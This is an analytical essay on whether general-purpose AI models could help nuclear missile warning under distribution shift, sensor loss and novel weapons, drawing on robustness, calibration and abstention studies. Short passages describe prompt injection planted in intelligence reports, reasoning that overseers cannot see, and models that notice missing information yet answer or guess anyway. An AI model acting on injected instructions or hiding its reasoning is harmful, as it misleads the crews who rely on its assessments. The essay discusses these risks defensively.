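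Some results reverse the pattern in the averages. When noise turned random pixels black or white, the larger model's score for labelling pixels fell to 39.0, compared with 46.9 for the smaller one. Under Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount, the larger model scored 45.1 and the smaller one 48.5. GeoRSCLIP, a similar pair of models, showed both reversals. In these cases, the models that were more accurate on ordinary images were less accurate under shift. Size may not be the cause, because the larger models also divide each image into finer patches.

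*RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) degraded images according to the published specifications of two satellites, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. Making each pixel four times as wide lowered scores by an average of 33 per cent relative to clean images, and heavy sensor noise lowered them by 10 per cent. The models had different weaknesses. On one dataset, DINOv3-Sat lost 81 per cent of its score with coarse pixels and almost nothing with an error in brightness calibration, while RAMEN lost 16 per cent with coarse pixels and 17.5 per cent with the calibration error. A buyer who tested only with coarse pixels would therefore have chosen RAMEN, the model most sensitive to calibration error.

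Several kinds of damage combined could lower performance by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst of them alone. In a war, a sensor could easily be damaged in several ways at once.

### Familiar objects in new conditions

A known missile on an unfamiliar route, or recorded by a new satellite, is a familiar object in new conditions. *EarthShift*, by Doerksen and Kerner, introduced a public test of this kind for satellite images, covering changes in region, time period, scale and sensor. Eight general-purpose satellite models did about 20 per cent worse on the shifted data, regardless of their size, design or training method. Ordinary image models and models trained only for the task were about as robust as the satellite models.

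The share of performance lost under shift did not shrink with model size, which is discouraging for anyone who expects broad training on satellite images to remove the problem. The better models can still be useful, because a model that starts with higher performance and loses the same share of it still ends higher.

One reason may be that larger models can learn the same shortcuts as smaller ones. A classifier might recognise seabirds by the water behind them, then fail when one stands on land. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) enlarged standard classifiers on a bird test like this and found no improvement. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images of buildings and land uses, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but larger models brought no further gain. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, size had no effect. A missile-warning model that identifies launches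 partly by their location, because every launch in its training data came from a known site, could keep that shortcut at any size.

Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction software works from dozens of measurements of each track. These measurements form a table, and general-purpose models now exist for tables too. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine such models on three real datasets. Models that were more accurate on ordinary data tended to be proportionally more accurate on shifted data, and none was consistently above or below this trend. Models trained on real tables were more accurate than those trained on synthetic tables, but shift reduced their accuracy by about as much. The type of shift affected the results more than the choice of model did.

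In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), extra training data made one family of neural networks more accurate on ordinary data but less accurate on shifted data in several datasets. This happened when the researchers used ordinary data to choose the networks' settings and decide when to stop training. Making those choices with data that resembled the shifted test helped. A warning developer with a handful of glider recordings might therefore get more from them by using them to choose between models than by adding them to thousands of ballistic tracks for training. The newest general-purpose models for tabular data benefited more consistently from extra data, even under difficult shifts.

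Results are more favourable in text search. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that robustness to shift rose smoothly with model size in both English and Chinese, though more slowly than ordinary performance.

#### Readings over time

A missile track is a series of readings over time, and general-purpose models for such series have a useful property. Many of them first subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their spread, make a forecast, then reverse the two steps. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove that a model *f* of this kind satisfies

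f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

for any positive *a* and any *b*. If every reading doubles, so does the forecast, and the error relative to the readings stays the same. A shift in overall level or scale can therefore be enormous without making the model any worse.

Researchers tested two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on traffic-sensor data in nine settings, such as a change from weekdays to weekends. In seven, the models did as well or better after the shift. In one of the others, weekend traffic in San Diego, error rose by up to 29 per cent, although that shift was the mildest in its dataset by standard measures. An attempt to adapt one of the models during use did not restore the lost accuracy. Models trained for the traffic task were more accurate, both overall and on those weekends, but they had the advantage of combining data from neighbouring sensors, whereas the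 general-purpose models forecast each sensor separately.

For infrared tracks, this property could make the dispute over how bright a glider is matter less. If the simulator made every reading 17 times too bright, a model that rescales each track would still receive almost the same input. It would still have trouble if the glider brightened and faded on a different schedule than in the simulator. Rescaling also removes absolute brightness, which can help distinguish a large rocket from a small one, so designers would have to supply it separately.

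### Wholly new classes

A glide vehicle or an orbital weapon would be a new class for a model trained on neither. A classifier with a fixed list of answers can't name something missing from the list, however large the classifier is.

CLIP and similar models could partly solve the problem of recognising new weapons because they match pictures against written labels. An analyst could add the label "hypersonic glide vehicle" without retraining the model. However, using labels alone was less accurate than training on examples in the satellite tests that Li and colleagues report in *REOBench*. The larger RemoteCLIP classified 81.1 per cent of scenes correctly from labels alone, against 95.5 per cent after its final layer was trained on examples. For the larger GeoRSCLIP, the figures were 66.1 and 97.4 per cent. These tests were favourable because the scenes were ordinary and both models had probably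 been trained on captioned pictures of similar ones, whereas few captioned infrared recordings of gliders are likely to exist outside secret archives.

The other hope is out-of-distribution detection, in which the software at least flags unfamiliar input. Almansour and Tonguz tested six methods of flagging single images from a different aerial collection. Such methods are commonly scored by the chance that the detector rates a random shifted image as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The six methods scored 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95 per cent of the shifted images, they also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the ordinary ones. At that rate, a crew with more than 200 potential missile events a day would receive roughly 170 flags or more, nearly all for familiar clutter.

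Those figures are for the smallest network, ResNet-18, so they don't show whether detection improves with scale. The test also used familiar kinds of scene from a new source, and a glider's long, hot track might be much easier to flag than a slightly different photograph of a beach.

Comparing groups of images worked better. Some methods reliably detected the change from 16 images, and others needed 32 or 64. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) shows why a larger model cannot eliminate this delay. In its method, a small network receives one old and one new sample and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. Each correct guess multiplies a running score by 1.46, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm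 to 1 per cent, but even a network that is always right needs 13 samples. Luo and colleagues designed the method for gradual change over repeated episodes, such as ageing sensors, and say it is unsuitable for a sudden rare event.

### Missing sensors

The last row of the Qwen3-VL table is a crude test of a lost sensor, because the researchers removed the picture and left only the text. All three sizes then scored about 24 per cent, so the largest version's 9-point lead had come entirely from making better use of the picture. For missile warning, this suggests that a more capable model's performance may fall further when a satellite stops sending data, though it need not end up worse than a smaller model's.

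The models also kept answering when they had no picture, and got roughly 40 per cent of the easier questions right from clues in the wording and general knowledge. A warning model that lost its radar could similarly keep producing plausible threat scores from patterns learned in training, and the crew might not notice unless it reported which inputs it had used.

Damage to one face of a radar is more like an image with missing pieces. *REOBench* tests models on images with gaps like those caused by a fault in the Landsat 7 satellite. In scene classification, the smaller RemoteCLIP model lost 7.9 points and the larger one lost 1.2. In labelling every pixel, they lost 12.5 and 5.5 points. But the larger GeoRSCLIP model lost 15.4 points on the pixel task and the smaller one lost 12.8, so larger models did not always lose less.

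Designers often prepare a model for missing inputs by hiding some of them at random during training, so that it learns to work from the rest. Several satellite models in *REOBench* learned in a related way, by reconstructing hidden patches of images, but in scene classification this practice did not carry over to artificial gaps. Four of these models lost between 26 and 32 points, while the larger models trained on pictures and text lost less than 2. The comparison is imperfect because the final layers had trained only on complete images, and the artificial gaps may not have looked like the hidden patches.

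Hiding whole sensors at random during training causes a further problem in missile warning, because it stops the model from learning that a sensor's silence can itself be evidence of an attack. If designers switch off the radar in a tenth of all training examples, whether or not there is an attack, silence is equally likely in both cases. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the model learns to ignore it. In the earlier invented example, the correct ratio was 500 in peacetime and 2.5 during a conventional war against radars, so ignoring the silence would be a fairly small mistake in the conventional war and a very large one in a surprise attack in peacetime. A separate calculation could restore the missing evidence if someone supplied the right ratio for the situation.

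### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

An inaccurate model is less dangerous if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (a different study from the image-classifier comparison of the same name), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in 16 image models on four satellite and aerial datasets. Average accuracy was 84 per cent on clean images, 34 per cent under moderate artificial cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. Sensor noise reduced accuracy more, to 15 per cent at the middle setting.

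Nearly all the models became overconfident. The standard measure, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was under 0.04 on clean images. Under moderate cloud it reached 0.40 for models trained on satellite images and 0.24 for general image models. With a gap of 0.40, a model might report 75 per cent confidence and be right 35 per cent of the time. The gap in the Air Force's test of its target recogniser was wider still.

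Images that are entirely under cloud are a fair test of a model's calibration. Most of the information is gone, so no model could score well on accuracy, but a well-calibrated model would lower its confidence to match.

Models trained on satellite images were more overconfident than general models at every level of all three kinds of image damage, even though the two groups had performed alike on clean images. The internal activity of the satellite-trained models also changed less when the image deteriorated, which may be why their confidence stayed high. However, the two groups differed in design as well as in training data. One satellite-trained model, Panopticon, was also an exception to the pattern. Swin-Tiny had the best calibration under cloud despite being one of the smaller models.

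The usual fixes for overconfidence mostly failed. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores by one factor chosen on clean data, left the satellite-trained models' gap under moderate cloud at 0.40. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, but for one model it made things worse under the heaviest cloud. This is a weak test of the multi-model voting that Shaw and colleagues propose for missile warning, because all five classifiers shared the same underlying network. A different kind of final layer roughly halved overconfidence under severe cloud but tripled the gap on clean images.

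Abstention, here discarding the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence, raised the accuracy of the remaining answers on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as damage increased. Sending only low-confidence tracks to an analyst would therefore let many errors through. Lehmann and colleagues think signals from inside the network are more promising than its stated confidence, but whether they would improve calibration is not yet known.

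### Robust, or already familiar

A broadly trained model can do well on a shifted test because it copes with new conditions, or because its training data already included those conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the second explanation has made many older tests unreliable. ImageNet-C, long the standard collection of damaged photographs, contains blur, noise and compression faults. These were new to models trained on clean pictures, but broadly trained models learn from web images, many of which are blurred or badly compressed.

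*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) considers overlap between training and test pictures unlikely to affect its results much, since earlier checks found only isolated cases in which it changed performance. But removing copies of the test pictures from the training data leaves in other pictures with the same kind of blur or in the same style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore separated whole styles, such as natural photographs and artistic renderings, and found that examples of the tested style in the training data explained a significant part of CLIP's performance.

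Li, Klein and their co-authors invented six distortions to test web-trained models on images unlike their training data. One rebuilds each picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 image models and 19 people on 16 categories of object. Many models did poorly, but the best matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. This is the best evidence in this section that progress has brought real robustness, because the models are unlikely to have trained on anything similar. It is also a reason not to assume that a human analyst will always handle a strange input better than software.

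The same study shows that a broadly trained model still benefits from training on specific distortions. One large web-trained model classified 99.8 per cent of undistorted pictures correctly but only 45 per cent of the mosaics. After training on the distortions, it classified 81 per cent of the mosaics correctly. About two thirds of its original errors on mosaics were therefore avoidable, because the pictures contained information that broad training had not taught the model to use.

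Faruk and colleagues found a similar but limited benefit when they retrained the final layers of their satellite models on damaged images. The average loss from severe noise fell from 15.6 to 3.7 per cent. The loss from coarse pixels fell from 52 per cent but was still 20 per cent, perhaps because blurring had destroyed detail that retraining could not recover. They note that these gains apply to damage someone has anticipated.

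Web training is likely to help missile-warning models least with novel weapons. The public web contains many blurred pictures and satellite images and some films of rocket launches, so a web-trained model may have learned something useful about noise, cloud and odd viewing angles. Its training data presumably included few or no infrared tracks from Russian and Chinese gliders. *LAION-C* used more than 336,000 training images to make the six distortions familiar to a model. A warning developer could produce that many glider tracks only by simulation.

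## What general-purpose AI models could do in missile warning

A classifier has to identify an unfamiliar missile in one step, using what it learned in training. The general-purpose models of late 2026 can also write programs, run calculations and work on one problem for hours. Developers could use such a model to simulate new weapons before a crisis, to interpret sensor data during one, or to rewrite the processing software after an enemy has destroyed some sensors. Current uses of AI seem more modest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, simpler forms of AI already operate in areas such as early-warning sensors, and AI may spread to decision-support tools as confidence in it grows.

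### Writing simulations before a crisis

Engineers often need months to build and approve a simulation of a single threat. A general-purpose model could write flight and sensor code for hundreds of variants of a glider, each with a different mass, brightness and way of turning. It could then rerun each flight with a radar missing or a satellite dazzled. Engineers would use the results to retrain a narrow model, such as a false-track filter. The general-purpose model would never handle live data, so the crew would depend only on a small program that engineers had already tested.

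In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) tried this division of labour on a civilian task, flagging unusual stretches in a series of readings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly edited one short program for an hour, producing about 100 versions. A fixed test scored each version on how well it found artificial faults, such as a frozen sensor or a cycle with the wrong period, in otherwise normal data. Although the search used no real labelled faults, the best programs took more first places than any rival on TSB-AD, an established benchmark that includes spacecraft telemetry, and beat several neural networks.

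Practice on the faults Berghaus invented therefore carried over to other faults. One of the programs models all the data channels together, so it reacts when their usual relationship breaks, even if each channel looks normal by itself. A warning network could use a similar program to catch an opponent replaying old data from one radar.

More capable models also seemed to write better detectors. Berghaus gave the same job to GPT-5.6 Terra and to MiniMax-2.5, a smaller open model. The Opus programs did best overall, though Terra's was slightly ahead on the multi-channel part of TSB-AD. Each model had only one session for each type of data, so luck may explain some of the difference.

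AI agents have done well at retraining other models too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

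Both experiments gave the AI a score to improve. Results on ordinary work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capability. Building a missile simulator from incomplete intelligence is probably more like that work than like raising a score.

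The main danger is that the simulated weapons won't resemble the real ones. Berghaus describes the generator of artificial faults as "an explicit prior over what an anomaly can look like". The generator drew on a published catalogue of typical faults, and the real faults in the benchmark were probably of similar kinds. A missile simulator is also a prior, but there is no catalogue of the weapons that China and Russia have yet to build.

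*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of how well models anticipate other people's designs. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models could match the tasks and general methods that researchers took up, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. By analogy, a model might correctly expect an orbital weapon that releases a glider, but get the timing of the braking burn or the behaviour of the decoys wrong. Weapons may also be harder to anticipate than academic research because their designers are more secretive.

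A developer doesn't need an exact guess if the simulations cover a wide enough range. But ten uncertain properties with five plausible values each give almost ten million combinations, and a property that nobody thought to vary stays fixed in all of them. In 1960, radar echoes from the moon caused a false missile warning at Thule. A simulator that covered every conceivable missile and meteor would not have included those echoes.

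### Interpreting the sensor picture during a crisis

A narrow model usually returns a score, whereas a general-purpose model could list several explanations for the data, calculate what each sensor should have recorded under each one, and compare those predictions with the actual readings.

Suppose a satellite is tracking a hot object at an altitude of 50 kilometres, and a radar 1,500 kilometres away has detected nothing. The radar should have an ordinary warhead high above the Earth in view, so the lack of a detection is evidence against a warhead. It is expected if the object is a glider, because a glider at 50 kilometres would still be below the radar's horizon. Both inferences depend on the radar working.

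Comparing explanations only with one another can be badly misleading. For example, a model might consider two explanations that were equally likely beforehand, where the readings have a one-in-a-million chance under one and a one-in-ten-million chance under the other. Bayes' rule then gives the better explanation a probability of 91 per cent, even though it fits the readings very poorly. A useful model would therefore report how well its best explanation fits, as well as how much more probable it is than the others, and would abstain if none of the explanations fitted.

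#### Puzzles with unstated rules

The best-known public test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations is a set of small grid games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, and that the score depends on how few actions this takes. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as the ratio of the human action count to the model's, squared. A model that completes a level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent on it, so a model can complete a fair number of levels and still have a low score.

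ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organisation that runs the test, lists these scores from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 2.82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

Better memory accounts for part of the jump. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's software, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that memory and planning software had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the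 public games from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent.

The NVIDIA system wrote down a prediction for each batch of moves and compared it with the result. Retrodict, a program listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, accepts a proposed rule only if the rule reproduces everything recorded so far. *Algebraic World Model* wrote the rules of 25 games in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then froze the rules and tested them on new sequences of play, where they accepted every valid move. Warning software could likewise reject any explanation that failed to reproduce the whole track, including the times when a working sensor detected nothing.

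These results strongly suggest that AI can do more than repeat what it has seen before. But a player learns a game's rules by pressing buttons, while a warning crew mostly has to watch. The crew can point a radar at a patch of sky or telephone a damaged station, but it can't replay the attack to find out what a strange object does. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed goals and are deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect. The games have no noise and no opponent trying to deceive the player.

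Giving a model the rules may not be enough either. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, on text games with hidden rules, and the model failed to finish one game even when given the rules. A model could have similar trouble with a glider even when given its equations of motion. Gemini did finish all five text games that imitated ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, so developers might get better results by giving a model a written summary of each track instead of an image.

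#### Sensor readings and conflicting reports

Results on raw readings are weaker. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 51.5 per cent on questions about heart recordings, share prices and weather data, compared with 44.0 per cent for GPT-4o. In *TimeSage-MT* (2026), six models that could write and run code scored between 35 and 40 on 240 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 scoring highest. The models' main problems were misreading basic properties of the data and choosing poor settings for the analysis, rather than running the code. All of these models predate the jump on ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 could do.

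*AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a task close to telling an orbital weapon from a satellite. Its 399 questions cover why a spacecraft manoeuvred, how large the manoeuvre was and whether it posed a threat. The simulated tracks contain noise and gaps. The accompanying reports range from official statements to social media rumours, and some contradict each other.

The tests covered only open models, including several with 20 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 was best at inferring intent and QwQ at assessing threats. GPT-OSS gave usable numbers more often than any other model on questions about the manoeuvre itself, but for only 136 of the 241 questions. A model could therefore write a convincing account of an orbital manoeuvre without calculating its size. A conventional tracking program could do that calculation and pass the answer to the model.

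Better sensors may help more than better reasoning. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), one model answered questions about pictures by querying a second model that could see them. On 100 difficult cases from one dataset, replacing a weak image model with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite raised accuracy from 61.2 to 81.0 per cent. Gemini alone scored 85.2 per cent, though a gap that small could be chance in 100 cases. On another dataset, a different Gemini model scored 61.6 per cent alone and 67.0 per cent when a reasoning model queried it. A reasoning model may therefore be most useful when the sensors are poor, but it cannot reduce error below the minimum that the data allow.

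A model that reads intelligence reports has a weakness that a track classifier lacks. An opponent could plant a false report, or hide instructions to the model in a document it is likely to read. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists this second technique, called prompt injection, among the ways to distort early-warning analysis. Developers could limit the damage by having the model produce one assessment from sensor data alone and another that includes the reports, so the crew could see how much the reports changed the assessment.

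A written explanation also helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), Astra can do harder tasks than past models without visible reasoning. Similarly, ARC Prize could not read the internal state that OpenAI's memory software for GPT-6 preserved. An analyst can still check the physics in an explanation, but not whether the model relied on it.

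### Abstaining when information is missing

If an attacker has destroyed half the radars, the most useful answer may be that the remaining data aren't enough to answer the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain when a question lacks a necessary fact. The models were good at the complete questions, but abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of the incomplete ones.

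Models often detected that information was missing but answered anyway. After a first round of extra training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised missing information in 77.8 per cent of the incomplete questions but abstained in only 63.6 per cent. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length tended to abstain less reliably than versions without that training, even though they identified the missing information early on.

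Gu and colleagues largely fixed the second step by training models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it wasn't. After this training, the models abstained in nearly every case where they detected a gap. A warning model could make the same decision before assessing each track, but it would still give unsupported answers whenever it failed to notice that a sensor was missing. A reliable status signal from each sensor would make it less likely to miss the loss.

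The training rewards need care. In this study, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, lost 1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and got 0 for any wrong answer. Let *p* be the probability that a question is answerable, and *q* the chance of getting it right if it is. On these points alone, answering pays better than abstaining when

pq > 1 − 2p, which is the same as p > 1 / (2 + q)

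If *q* is one half, the model should answer whenever *p* is above 40 per cent, even though its chance of being right could be as low as one in five. That threshold may suit an exam, but missile warning would need a heavy penalty for wrong answers.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, which implies that about 22 per cent of its answers were wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 69 per cent of the questions it did not get right. The figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have preferred the model that guesses more.

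Those questions test memory, though, and lacking a fact is different from losing a radar. AbstentionBench is somewhat closer because some of its questions leave out necessary information. A version described in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) has 8,220 questions from 20 datasets, and 44.7 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would fail more than half the test. Constant abstention would be just as useless in a nuclear war, since damaged sensors might leave every track uncertain. The model would also have to report what it could still rule out and which sensor would resolve the uncertainty if the crew could restore it.

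### Response times

The Pentagon request that Peck described calls for results to be displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Large models write their reasoning one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a model could write 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, in five seconds. A 10,000-token analysis would take 100 seconds.

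The amount of data is another obstacle. The requested 20 to 30 megabytes a minute would be roughly 5 to 7.5 million tokens if it were plain text. Much of it will be video and radar data, which other programs would have to condense before a language model could use it.

Conventional software should display the tracks within two seconds, and the general-purpose model can add its analysis a minute or two later. That delay is tolerable for a missile with a 30-minute flight. But if radar first detects a glider two minutes before impact, the analysis would arrive too late unless satellites had tracked the glider during its glide.

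Long reasoning may not always be necessary. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory software and 35.2 per cent without it. A model that had followed a crisis for days and kept good records of every sensor might therefore assess a new track quickly. But a short answer gives the crew less reasoning to check, and they would have little time to check it. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

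### Rewriting the software after sensor losses

Losing a radar changes what the remaining data mean. Someone has to mark the blind sector as unsearched, adjust the detection thresholds and stop the fusion software from waiting for confirmation from the lost radar. A two-second delay doesn't matter for this work. Iran's campaign against radars in the Gulf went on for weeks, so a correct repair within hours would have been valuable. In a nuclear attack that began and ended within an hour, the same repair would probably come too late.

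Berghaus's experiment suggests that an hour can be enough to write a good detector, at least when the test software already exists. GPT-6 Astra has also extended its own programs as conditions changed. In one ARC-AGI-3 game it began with a program for navigating a maze, then added code for guards and later for moving patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

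Few systems now in use adapt this way. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) found that most stay fixed after deployment or only update a memory, and seldom change the underlying model.

Testing the repair is the hard part. Engineers could take recordings of past launches, delete the data from the lost sensors, and check that the new software still finds every missile. They can prepare much of this in peacetime by rehearsing the loss of each radar. But recordings can't reproduce an unfamiliar kind of jamming or a weapon that has just appeared.

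Engineers testing the new software on live data would soon notice if it let through too many false alarms, since more than 50 occur every six hours at the Space Force's peacetime rate. A six-hour test has only about a 4 per cent chance of including a real missile event, however, so a repair that made the software miss real missiles could look successful because few alarms would appear. Engineers could catch some of these mistakes by running the old software alongside the new and examining every track on which the two disagreed.

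A warning centre could also lose access to the model. The most capable models run in large data centres, and Iran struck communications as well as radars. A centre cut off from those models would need one small enough to run on site, and smaller models may be far worse at unfamiliar problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released a month after GPT-6, scored under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the gap between the two could be due to the supporting software, but a military buyer should not assume that the small version of a model is as able as the large one.

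### Progress where answers can be checked

Much of the favourable evidence comes from tasks with quick, reliable feedback. A game shows whether a move worked, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a benchmark scores each program. Developers can train a model on millions of such results, and the model can use them to correct itself as it works. No such results exist for a real nuclear missile attack, so rapid progress in mathematics and programming may not carry over to judging whether one is under way.

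Judging research proposals is somewhat analogous, because nobody can quickly check whether a proposal is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test included 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

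Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50 per cent, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model, so it can't reliably rank them. Models may also have had trouble with pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one. A reader of *TASTE*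 objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

The analogy has a deeper limit, because *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A warning model's answer is right or wrong regardless of what experts think, since an incoming object either is a missile or isn't, even if the crew learns which too late.

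Missile warning also has more feedback than the argument implies. The Space Force records dozens, perhaps hundreds, of real missile events a year. After each test or space launch, analysts can compare the model's prediction with what actually flew and where it came down. The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf have added data from real attacks, some of which took place while radars were damaged. Checks against the laws of physics can expose some false tracks within seconds. A developer could train and test a model on all of this, and should expect it to get better at detecting, tracking and identifying missiles.

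Past cases can't show a developer whether a model can tell if a missile carries a nuclear warhead, or if a silent radar means that a nuclear attack has begun. For every past alarm and lost radar, the correct answer was that no nuclear attack was under way. A program that always gave this answer would have a perfect record, as might an excellent model. Military exercises can add simulated attacks to the record, but their designers decide what an attack looks like, so a model could score well on every exercise by learning what those designers expect.
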